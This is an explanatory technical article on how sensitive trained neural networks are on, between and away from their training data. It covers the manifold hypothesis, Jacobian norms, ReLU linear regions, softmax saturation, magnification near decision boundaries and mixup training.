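# Sensitivity of Trained Neural Networks On and Off the Data Manifold

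## What does it mean to be on or off the data manifold, and how is sensitivity measured?

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each thing the image might show. Its sensitivity at an input is how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Photographs, handwritten digits and sentences fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. This part is often pictured as a thin curved surface called the data manifold, and training directly constrains the network only there. The network's sensitivity off the manifold matters for understanding why imperceptible changes to an image can flip a prediction, and whether we can use the network's behaviour to detect unfamiliar inputs.

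Most of the measurements are made on image classifiers. The usual small dataset is MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is a list of 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 784-dimensional space. An MNIST classifier turns that point into ten raw scores called logits, one for each digit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives ten probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights until the correct digit gets a high probability on the training images.

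### The data manifold

Gradually rotating an image of a handwritten 3 traces a curve in pixel space, because each angle gives a new image and therefore a new point. The curve is one-dimensional, even though the space has 784 dimensions, because the angle alone fixes a position on it. *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1991) illustrates this with a rotating 3 and points out that n adjustable transformations of one image, such as rotation, shifting and scaling, produce a surface of at most n dimensions.

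The manifold hypothesis extends this to whole datasets. It holds that real inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) gives the intuition for images. Drawing pixel values at random would practically never produce something that looks like a photograph, so natural images are extremely sparse among all possible images. But a slightly deformed photograph is still a photograph, so the set is also continuous.

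The tangent direction at a point on the rotation curve is the direction in which the curve is heading, so a change along it stays on the manifold to first order. Simard and colleagues computed it by rotating the image by a very small angle, subtracting the original pixel by pixel, and dividing by the angle. Adding a little of this tangent vector to the 3 gives something very close to a rotated 3, but because the curve bends, adding a lot gives a smeared image that no rotation would produce.

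A normal direction is perpendicular to every tangent direction, so moving along it leaves the manifold at once. For a circle drawn on a sheet of paper, the tangent direction runs along the circle and the normal direction points straight in or out. The number of independent normal directions is the codimension, which equals the input dimension minus the manifold's dimension. It is 1 for the circle and 783 for the rotating MNIST digit. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels in which a simple shape changes only in size, angle and position. These images form a four-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional input space, so the codimension is 4,092.

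### Three senses of "off the manifold"

Researchers use "off the manifold" in three senses. It can describe a *normal direction*, in which a change moves an input off the manifold from a data point. It can describe an *intermediate point*, which lies on a path between data points, such as a half-and-half blend of two images. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) observes that the pixel-wise average of two natural images is not a natural image, so such a blend usually lies off the manifold even though real data surround it. The phrase can also describe a *far point*, an input distant from all training data, such as an image of random static.

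Two made-up functions show how badly a finding about one of these can fail to carry over to the others. Suppose all data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and let r be a point's distance from the origin. Both functions below are constant on the circle, so we could not tell them apart by their values there, however much data we had.

| Where the slope is taken | (r² − 1)² | tanh(10(r − 1)) |
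|---|---|---|
| Data point (1, 0), normal direction | 0 | 10 |
| Intermediate point (0.5, 0.5), halfway between two data points | 1.41 | 0.11 |
| Far point (10, 0) | 3,960 | practically 0 |

The left-hand function is flat in every direction at the data and steep everywhere else. The right-hand function is steep in the normal direction at the data and nearly flat both between the data points and far away from them. Determining which function a trained network resembles, if either, requires separate experiments for each sense.

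### How far real data fit the picture

A dataset's dimension can be estimated from the distances between each point and its nearest few neighbours, because on a d-dimensional surface the number of neighbours within a radius grows like the radius to the power d. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates of 7 to 13 for MNIST, depending on how many neighbours were used. The estimates were 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and 26 to 43 for the much larger photo collection ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 pixel values. The paper also tests the method on images that a generative model produced from ten free numbers, and the estimates settle around 10.

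Estimates of intrinsic dimension are more reliable as orders of magnitude than as exact figures. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), five of the eight estimators run on the MNIST images of the digit 1 gave values between 7.9 and 10, and one gave 85.

There is also little reason to expect the data to lie on a single smooth surface of one fixed dimension. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose several separate surfaces, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. One handwritten 2 can be morphed into another through a series of 2s, but morphing a 2 into an 8 passes through images that are neither. As evidence, they trained a separate image generator for each class, and together these outperformed a single generator with the same computing budget on four of five datasets.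 The exception was CIFAR-100, which they attribute to too few images per class. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) calls the hypothesis misnamed, because a low-dimensional shape need not be a manifold. For example, three lines meeting in a Y are one-dimensional but are not a manifold, because the junction does not look like a line. The data plausibly have low dimension, and "manifold" is a convenient idealisation of this.

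The data manifold is not low-dimensional everywhere. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) measured the dimension around individual ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels, with a network that removes noise. If the plausible images near a picture fill a flat patch of d dimensions, the best possible denoiser can remove the noise perpendicular to the patch but cannot detect the noise along it. Its expected squared error is then d times the noise variance, so dividing by the variance gives d. The measured dimension was low for pictures of a small object on a blank background but close to the full 4,096 for pictures full of dense texture, even at fairly large noise levels.

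Part of the gap between this result and that of Pope and colleagues is probably due to scale, because nearest-neighbour estimates depend on the distances between whole photographs, which are large. Still, a photograph of gravel probably remains plausible after a small change in most directions. The manifold description suits handwritten digits better than photographs in general, so evidence from MNIST may not carry over to photographs.

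Real data also carry noise in every direction. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) photographed the same scale-model scenes under progressively dimmer light. The estimated dimension of the raw images rose from between 2 and 3 in good light to between 31 and 36 in the darkest setting. The scenes had not changed, so the extra dimensions came from sensor noise, which shifts each image slightly in random directions. The data therefore form a layer around the surface, and *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) describes this layer as having a thickness. A step in a normal direction that is shorter than this thickness does not really leave the data.

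Theoretical work often replaces the curved surface with a flat one, a linear subspace, and the usual evidence for this comes from principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which a dataset varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 86 components hold 90% of the variance of MNIST and 153 hold 95%. For CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 components hold 90% and 216 hold 95%.

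Those numbers show that the data are concentrated, but a subspace that holds most of the variance is different from a curved manifold. A circle is one-dimensional, but the smallest flat set that contains it is the whole plane. Similarly, a rotating digit traces a curve that bends through many pixel dimensions, and a subspace has to include all of them. This is why the principal-component count for MNIST (86) is much larger than the neighbour-based estimates (7 to 13). A subspace also contains every average of its points, including the blends that are not digits.

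Many normal directions therefore lie inside the 86-dimensional subspace. If the manifold has 13 dimensions, at least 73 of the directions in that subspace are not tangent to it at any given point. A theorem about directions perpendicular to the subspace applies only to the remaining 698. The data also varies along those 698 directions, which share the last 10% of the variance. On average, each has about a seventieth of the variance of a direction in the subspace.

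### The Jacobian norm

The standard measure of local sensitivity uses the input-output Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. The Frobenius norm of J, written ‖J‖ and called the Jacobian norm here, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, explain what the number means by adding random noise to the input. Let δ be Gaussian noise with variance ε in each input, independent across inputs. For small noise the output changes by approximately Jδ, and the average squared size of that change is

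E‖Jδ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ E[δⱼδₖ]

= ε Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = ε‖J‖².

The second line follows because E[δⱼδₖ] is ε when j = k and zero otherwise. So the average squared change in the output is about ε times the squared Jacobian norm.

At the point (2, 1), the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂ has derivatives 2x₁ = 4 with respect to x₁ and 3 with respect to x₂, so its Jacobian is the single row (4, 3), with norm √(16 + 9) = 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each input has variance ε = 0.0001. The formula gives an average squared change of 0.0001 × 25 = 0.0025, or a typical change of 0.05. The exact average squared change, including the effect of the curvature of x₁², is 0.00250003.

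An average over directions hides how much sensitivity varies between them. In the same example, a step in the direction (4, 3) changes f at a rate of 5 per unit of length, while a small step in the perpendicular direction (−3, 4) hardly changes it. The contrast grows with the number of inputs. For one output and 784 inputs, random noise is typically 28 times as long as its standard deviation in any one direction (28 is the square root of 784), and only the component along the gradient affects the output. A change of the same length along the gradient therefore moves the output 28 times as far as the noise typically does. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to alter a prediction, exploit this difference, so a modest Jacobian norm does not guarantee that a network will resist them.

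The norm also combines sensitivity to tangent and normal directions. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, so in Koulakis and Seibold's synthetic shape images, only 4/4,096 of its squared length, about 0.1%, lies along the manifold. Separating tangent from normal sensitivity requires estimating the tangent directions at each point.

Measured sensitivity also depends on whether the outputs are logits or probabilities. With two classes, the slope of a probability p equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A very confident network can therefore have a tiny Jacobian norm for its probabilities while its logits are still steep, an effect known as saturation. Novak and colleagues used probabilities because the norm for logits predicted test performance less well. That is a reasonable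 choice, but it means that low sensitivity by their measure can come from confidence alone.

### Linear regions

The Jacobian describes the slope at one point. A second measure, for networks built from ReLU units, is how often the slope changes. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the logits are an affine function of the input, meaning a fixed matrix times the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into linear regions. The logit Jacobian is constant inside each region and can jump at the boundaries.

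Novak and colleagues count crossings along a closed path by giving each input a binary code, with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. They place evenly spaced points along the path and add up the digits that change from each point to the next. If four successive points have the codes 110, 110, 100 and 101, the steps contribute 0, 1 and 1, and the return to the start contributes 2, for a total of 4. The points must be close together, or the count misses narrow regions.

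Counting all the linear regions in the input space is impractical. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that exact counting is intractable, under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer. It also identifies six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. One example network has six hidden units and computes only three different affine functions, but its units switch on and off in seven different combinations. Depending on the definition, this network has three, four, five or seven regions. Counting changes in the code records when units switch on or off, so it can register a crossing where the affine function stays the same.

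Crossing counts also depend heavily on network size. In principle, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. But Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, showed that in randomly initialised networks the number of regions along a line is, on average, only proportional to the number of units. In their MNIST networks, the number of regions along a line nearly equalled the number of units at the start and stayed within a small factor of it throughout training. A raw count is therefore of little use for comparing networks of different sizes. It is better suited to comparing places within a single network. Novak and colleagues used it this way, alongside the Jacobian norm, to compare closed paths through training images with random paths that do not pass near any.

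## Are trained networks flatter near their training data than elsewhere?

Novak and colleagues took both measurements along closed paths through the input space of an MNIST classifier, a fully connected network with 20 layers of 200 ReLU units. They trained it 128 times from different random starting weights, each time until it classified every training image correctly, and averaged the results.

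### Three paths through input space

Each path was an ellipse, sampled at about a million points. Some ellipses passed through three training images of different digits, and others through three of the same digit. The comparison paths were random ellipses, scaled so that a point on them is typically as far from the origin as a training image is. These random ellipses almost certainly pass nowhere near a real digit.

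Every point on an ellipse through the images x₁, x₂ and x₃ is a weighted mixture of the three. The point halfway between x₁ and x₂ is ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ − ⅓x₃, which looks like two overlaid digits with a faint negative of the third. The weights always add up to 1, and so do their squares (4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 in this case). So if the three images have the same length as vectors and are equally similar to one another, every point on the ellipse has that length too. A difference in sensitivity between the images and the mixtures is then unlikely to be a side effect of length.

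The Jacobian norm fell sharply near each of the three training images and rose again between them. It rose more between images of different digits than between images of the same digit, possibly because two overlaid 3s look more like a real digit than a 3 overlaid on a 7. The density of region crossings followed the same pattern. Both measures stayed level around the random ellipses.

The level line for random ellipses is not very informative. No angle on a random ellipse is special, so the average over many of them would be level for any network. The evidence is in the dips on the other two kinds of ellipse.

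Novak and colleagues also mapped the boundaries between linear regions on a plane through three training images. They used a separate 15-layer network, trained on shifted, flipped and rotated digits, and plotted only the boundaries from its last hidden layer. After training, the boundaries no longer ran equally in all directions, and they were sparse around the three images.

The same paper links a low Jacobian norm at test images to better generalization, so it matters what the norm is picking up.

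### Saturation

The Jacobian norm in this experiment is the norm for probabilities, so confidence alone could produce the dips. Let z be the vector of logits and p the vector of probabilities. Differentiating the softmax function gives ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. By the chain rule,

J(p) = (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J(z),

where J(p) and J(z) are the Jacobians of the probabilities and the logits, and diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) applies this formula inside a single linear region. There J(z) is constant, so any change in J(p) comes entirely from the change in confidence.

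With two classes, the matrix in brackets reduces to the factor p(1 − p). If two points have identical logit slopes but p is 0.5 at the first and 0.999 at the second, the probability slopes at the first are about 250 times as steep.

Even a linear classifier would show the dips in sensitivity at the training points. Suppose the input is a single number x, the training points are at −1 and 1, and the difference between the two logits is 6.9x. This difference has the same slope everywhere, but the probability of the positive class has a slope of 1.7 at x = 0 and only 0.007 at the training point x = 1.

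The MNIST network is in a similar position. Training pushes the probability of the correct digit towards 1 at the training images, and the most probable digit has to change somewhere between an image of a 3 and an image of a 7. At that point the top two digits tie, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. Saturation could also explain why the norm rises less between images of the same digit, because the network may stay confident the whole way.

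An appendix to Novak and colleagues' own paper supports this reading. It derives an approximate formula for the Jacobian norm by assuming that the logit slopes hardly vary between logits or across the input space. If one of ten classes has most of the probability and the other nine share the rest equally, the formula gives a norm about 280 times smaller when that class has probability 0.999 than when it has 0.5. Novak and colleagues checked the theory on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the measured norms tracked the network's loss closely, as predicted. In related experiments, some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, as we would expect where a network is confidently wrong.

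*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) illustrates the effect with a small network trained on two concentric classes of points in the plane. The softmax confidence was flat over most of the plane, but the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits kept rising with distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

### Are the logits flat too?

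Saturation could cause the dips without any flattening of the logits. Evidence from large networks is mixed on whether the logits flatten as well.

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled thirty photographs from black to full brightness and measured the response of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network trained on ImageNet. For most of the photographs, the probability of the top class had levelled off by about 20% of full brightness. The logit for that class and the activity of the intermediate layers also levelled off, so the softmax function was not the only cause.

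But brightness is only one direction in a 150,528-dimensional input space. It is plausibly tangent to the data manifold, since a slightly dimmed photograph is still a photograph. A network could be flat along this direction and steep in all the others.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the largest rate at which the logits change in any direction from an input, whereas the Jacobian norm averages over directions. They computed this rate for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), at every training photograph in ImageNet. They then took the 1,000 photographs with the highest values and averaged them in pairs. The network was more sensitive at these blends than on the training set as a whole, but by less than a factor of two.

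Even that comparison is biased towards finding a difference, because the blends were made from the most sensitive photographs, and some of their extra sensitivity probably comes from those photographs. The claim that logits are much flatter at the data than between data points therefore has little support in large networks. The evidence for it comes mainly from small fully connected networks, where saturation may account for most of the measured dip.

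Training also does not flatten the logits at the training points in absolute terms, so "flat" can only mean flatter than at other inputs to the same trained network. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a harder variant of MNIST with only 40 input values, and found that the highest sensitivity at any training point grew 63-fold over training in a network with 256 hidden units and 40-fold in one with 65,536. In a ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, both the highest and the average sensitivity at ImageNet training photographs grew roughly with the square root of training time over the last 30 of 90 epochs (passes through the data).

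A toy problem in the same paper suggests that networks are steepest near the decision boundary. Khromov and Singh drew 45 points in the plane from three overlapping classes and trained a small network to classify them all correctly. The highest sensitivity was 136 at the training points and 144 among a million points spread across the plane. Because the classes overlapped, some training points were right beside the boundary, where the network was steepest.

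### What region counts add

Saturation does not affect the count of region crossings, because the count depends only on which hidden units are active, and the softmax comes after them. If we multiply the final-layer weights of a two-class network by three, a point with a probability of 0.91 moves to 0.999, and its probability slope falls by a factor of 27 even though the logits are three times as steep. Every hidden unit still switches on and off in the same places, so the count does not change. Confidence at the output therefore cannot explain the dips in crossing density that Novak and colleagues found.

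A low count means the slope rarely changes. The count doesn't measure how steep the slope is, since a single linear region can have any slope. A crossing may also change the slope a lot or hardly at all.

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in two convolutional networks, VGG8 and ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They shifted each of 1,024 training images around a small circle, joined the shifted copies with line segments, and counted the linear regions along those segments. They also measured how nonlinear the network was on each segment by the area between its output and a straight line joining the output's values at the two ends.

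The number of regions and the nonlinearity were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation between −0.15 and 0.27 depending on the network and how it was trained. Training on increasingly random labels made both networks more nonlinear, but the number of regions rose in ResNet18 and fell in VGG8. In a further experiment, the number of regions kept growing as ResNet18 was made wider, while the nonlinearity peaked at the width where the network could just fit every training label and then fell. Crossing density does dip near the data, but this is weak evidence that the function is smoother there in any sense that affects the output.

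### Where the regions go during training

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the region boundaries near data points throughout training. Around each data point, they placed 50 others by taking a tiny step forwards and backwards along each of 25 random perpendicular directions. They counted the hidden units that were active at some of these points and inactive at others. A high count means many region boundaries pass close to the data point.

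The count usually fell at first, rose until the network fitted the training data, and then fell again, often long after test accuracy had stopped improving. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the final fall began after about 10,000 of the 100,000 training steps. Random labels, which a network can only memorise, prolonged the rise and delayed the final fall. Humayun and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why the final fall comes so late.

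Test images went through the same phases as training images. In the MNIST networks, boundaries were denser around training images than around test images during the rise, but sparser by the end. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the counts for training and test images were nearly the same throughout. The thinning near data is therefore not limited to the images the network was trained on.

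In the MNIST network the count also fell around random points, so the region boundaries must have moved elsewhere. Humayun and colleagues computed the regions exactly on flat slices through three training images and found the region boundaries concentrated around the decision boundary. In one network, two patches near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two patches of the same area further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

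This suggests a different interpretation of the dips on the ellipses. A path from a 3 to a 7 has to cross the decision boundary, and most training images are some distance from it. The crossing density might be low at training images because of that distance rather than because they are data.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, offer a way to separate the two explanations. They trained small networks to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements of each. Before and after training, they counted crossings along straight lines between held-out cases and, as a control, along lines between random points on the same scale as the data. The table gives the change in the number of crossings, averaged over 50 combinations of data split and starting weights.

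| Line between | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two malignant tumours | −24.1% | −27.3% |
| Two benign tumours | −22.5% | −25.9% |
| A malignant and a benign tumour | +18.6% | +15.5% |
| Two random points | −4.3% | −9.2% |

All the lines in the first three rows begin and end at real data. In all 50 combinations, crossings fell on lines within each class and rose on lines between the classes. If closeness to data were all that mattered, crossings should have changed in the same direction on all these lines. The changes were largest in the deeper layers. On lines between two malignant tumours, crossings fell by 7.7% in the first hidden layer and by 48.5% in the third.

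Nearly all of these crossings also changed the slope of the output. Özkan and Hirsch checked 159,100 counts and found that 159,094 exactly matched the number of kinks in the output, so units that switch without affecting the output cannot explain the result. However, their networks had at most 192 hidden units, and they used only one dataset.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) provides weaker support. It compares four ways of training a network on points from two interlocking crescents. The ordinary classifier had the most linear regions, which fits the idea that drawing a decision boundary uses up linear regions, but the experiment is a two-dimensional toy problem.

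### Batch normalization and larger networks

The thinning of region boundaries near data late in training is the best replicated part of the claim. Humayun and colleagues found it in fully connected networks, in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and in small transformers, including a 12-layer language model. It occurs around test points as well as training points. But none of these networks used batch normalization, which most convolutional image classifiers use.

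Batch normalization shifts and rescales the input to each unit so that it averages zero over a batch of training examples. A ReLU unit switches on at zero, so the shift pulls its boundary into the middle of the data. Boundaries therefore tend to start close to the data, though the network can learn to move them away. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization to their CIFAR-10 network, the number of boundaries near the data went up and fell less late in training. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the number around test images kept rising.

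Gamba and colleagues also found that training can add regions near the data. Without data augmentation, the trained VGG8 had more regions than the untrained one on every path around a CIFAR-10 training image, and the trained ResNet18 had more on 79% of the paths.

These results are compatible with the dips that Novak and colleagues found. The results compare the same place before and after training, whereas the ellipses compare different places in one trained network. During training, the number of regions could grow around a photograph and grow even faster near the decision boundary. Testing this in a standard ImageNet classifier would require counting regions in both places, but Humayun and colleagues counted only around test images in theirs.

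## What happens on the path between two training examples?

On a path from an image of a 3 to an image of a 7, a correct classifier's output has to change, and this sets a minimum on its sensitivity. Suppose a two-class network outputs the probabilities (1, 0) at the start of a path and (0, 1) at the end. These two outputs are √2 apart, and no route between them is shorter. If x(s) is the input after a distance s along a path of length L, and v(s) is the direction of travel there, then

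∫₀ᴸ ‖J(x(s)) v(s)‖ ds ≥ √2.

The integrand is the directional slope, the rate at which the output changes along the path. The Jacobian norm is never smaller than this slope, so its integral is also at least √2.

If a network's output changes evenly by about 1.41 along a path of length 10, the slope is 0.14 everywhere. If the output is instead flat on 80% of the path, the whole change has to happen in the other 2 units of length, where the slope averages at least 0.71. A network that is flat near its training images therefore has to be steeper somewhere between images of different classes. This applies to any path, including one on which every image looks real, so a rise in sensitivity between classes is not evidence that leaving the manifold caused it.

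The argument doesn't determine where on the path the output changes. It also sets no minimum on how much the output changes along a path between two images of the same class, because the output is the same at both ends.

Softmax saturation is enough to concentrate the change in output probabilities around the decision boundary, even if the logits change at a steady rate. Only a measurement taken before the softmax can show whether the rest of the network also concentrates its response.

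### Magnification near decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, made such a measurement on hidden layers. Their volume element is √det(JᵀJ), where J is the Jacobian of a hidden layer's activations with respect to the input. It is the factor by which the layer enlarges a tiny volume of input space, and it equals the product of the layer's stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. A layer that scales one direction by 3 and the other by 0.5 has a volume element of 1.5, while its Jacobian norm is 3.04. In high dimensions, small differences in the stretch factors compound. If all 784 stretch factors of an MNIST network rise by 26%, the volume element grows by a factor of more than 10⁷⁸.

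They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on MNIST and computed the volume element at blends of two images. Before training, the volume element had no clear structure along the path. After training, it peaked near the middle, roughly where the predicted digit changes, and stayed small at the two images. A 34-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, and the contrast grew from its early layers to its late ones.

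Training also lowered the volume element at the CIFAR-10 photographs themselves. Khromov and Singh found that the highest logit sensitivity at training points grows during training. The two results are compatible because the volume element is the product of the stretch factors. If the factors go from 3 and 0.5 to 6 and 0.1, the largest doubles while the product falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

These bulges are evidence that training concentrates the network's response, because the path argument does not explain them. The hidden activations have to differ between the two classes, but they could change evenly along the path, with the final layer producing the boundary.

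It is less clear whether the response concentrates near the decision boundary or simply far from the data, because the middle of a blend is both. Schneider (2023), in *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors*, reports that decision boundaries generally lie where training data are sparse. Two results from Zavatone-Veth and colleagues help separate the explanations. On a plane through three photographs of frogs, which the network classified as frog throughout, the volume element varied only slightly. On a plane through three photographs of aeroplanes, the network mistook one region for a ship, and the volume element rose near that region's boundary. They also tested ambiguous digits from a generative model, which resemble handwriting but can be read as more than one digit. The volume element was larger on average at these images than at ordinary MNIST images.

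Both results suggest that sensitivity depends more on the decision boundary than on distance from the data, though two planes are a small sample and the paper calls the test on ambiguous digits preliminary. The results also fit a finding by Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, that networks are largely invariant to features that don't help distinguish the classes, since two frogs differ mainly in such features. The Jacobian norm on Novak and colleagues' ellipses rose somewhat between images of the same digit, but a small loss of confidence could cause that.

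Magnification near boundaries also depends on the training method. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained networks without labels using two methods, then fitted a simple classifier to each network's features. With Barlow Twins, the volume element rose near the classifier's boundaries, but with SimCLR it fell. They suspect the fall occurs because SimCLR scales every feature vector to the same length, which may make their measure inappropriate.

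The decision boundary midway between two training examples is usually not the nearest one to either example. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds boundaries close to natural inputs within large subspaces, across architectures and datasets. A network's output can therefore barely change on the way from one photograph towards another, even though a short step in a different direction would change its prediction.

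### Blends and paths along the manifold

A pixel-by-pixel blend of two images usually lies off the manifold because the manifold is curved. For example, one image might have a single bright pixel on a black background, and another might have that pixel ten places further right. The halfway blend has two half-bright pixels ten places apart, whereas an image on the manifold would have one bright pixel midway between those positions. Blending two photographs similarly produces two faint overlaid scenes.

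A generative model provides a different path. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Moving gradually from one image's code to another's produces a series of images that all look plausible if the model is good. The bright pixel, for example, would slide across the picture.

The sliding path is also much longer. The blend changes two pixels by 1 each, a distance of √2. The slide takes ten steps of that size, for a total of 14.1. If the two images belonged to different classes, the average slope would have to be at least 1 along the blend but only 0.1 along the slide. A path along the manifold can therefore have a gentler average slope just because it is longer, so a fair comparison has to account for length.

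### Low-loss paths within a class

A network could in principle give the same output all along a path between two images of the same class. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) searched for such paths in GoogLeNet in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*. They started with pairs of ImageNet photographs that the network classified almost perfectly, and computed the loss at 1,000 blends of each pair. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and it generally peaked somewhere between the two photographs.

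They started from the blend with the highest loss and adjusted its pixels to lower the loss, moving only at right angles to the line between the two photographs and staying close to the original blend. The adjusted image looked almost identical to the original blend, and its pixels changed by at most 1–5% of the brightest pixel value. Two straight segments through this image connected the photographs with a loss below 0.001, so p stayed above 0.999.

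The loss often rose only modestly along the unadjusted blends. In 5,000 same-class pairs, the median peak was 0.47 above the loss of the worse photograph, so p fell to about 63% of its value at that photograph. Vrabel and colleagues also paired photographs with adversarial images, such as a revolver altered so that the network classifies it as a golf ball. The median rise was then 5.30, which cuts p to about 1/200 of its value. The larger rise is unsurprising, because a blend that keeps 80% of the altered revolver keeps only 80% of the alteration.

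They used these loss curves to build a detector of adversarial images and tested it on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random ordinary one, was 0.97 and 0.98 for two advanced attacks but only 0.77 for a simple one.

We can learn little about training from the existence of low-loss paths, because Vrabel and colleagues also found one between two synthetic images in an untrained network. They conjecture that such paths are a general effect of high dimension. In their argument, they divide the input space into small cubes and label each by the network's approximate output there. In high dimensions every cube has a huge number of neighbours, so cubes with the same label almost always form connected routes. They assume that neighbouring cubes get their labels independently, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the argument is not a proof.

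Trained networks seem to be distinctive in that the straight path is already nearly good enough. Even on a low-loss path, though, the output is known to be steady only along the path. The search for the adjusted image resembles the search for an adversarial perturbation, and its success shows that the network is quite sensitive in some directions at right angles to the path.

### Training on blends

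Ordinary training specifies the output at the training images but not between them. *mixup* (2017) introduced a method that also specifies it in between, by training on blends of random pairs of examples and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

A blend of 70% frog and 30% horse gets target probabilities of 0.7 for frog and 0.3 for horse. The blending weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. As α approaches zero, λ is almost always close to 0 or 1, which gives ordinary training.

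If a network matched these targets exactly, its output probabilities would change at a constant rate along every path between two training images. On the path of length 10, the slope would be 0.14 everywhere. The logits, however, would change fastest near the training images. At a fraction t of the way along, the first probability would be 1 − t, so the difference between the logits would be ln((1 − t)/t). The size of its slope with respect to t is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 halfway along and 101 at t = 0.01.

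A real classifier can only approximate this. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) analyses a classifier with one input, p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + wx)), and training points at −1 and 1. When a quarter of the labels at −1 and three quarters of those at 1 are positive, ordinary training gives w = ln 3, or about 1.10. The paper proves that mixup, with λ uniform between 0 and 1, has a different optimal w. Numerically, it is about 1.09, so the effect is tiny.

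The effect is much larger when every label at −1 is negative and every label at 1 is positive. Ordinary training then has no optimum, because a larger w always fits better. Mixup has an optimum at about w = 3.5, where the slope of the probability is 0.9 at the midpoint and 0.1 at the training points. At w = 6.9, the slopes are 1.7 and 0.007. Mixup therefore lowers the peak slope between the classes and raises the slope at the training points.

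Blended labels become a problem when a blend coincides with a real example that has a different label. Suppose class A has training points at 0 and 2, and class B has one at 1. The halfway blend of the two A points also lies at 1 but is labeled A, and no function can fit both labels there. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) call this manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. They show an MNIST blend of a 1 and a 5 that looks like an 8 but is labeled half 1 and half 5. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to fit the original examples for a similar reason, but proves that mixup does fit the original examples under mild conditions.

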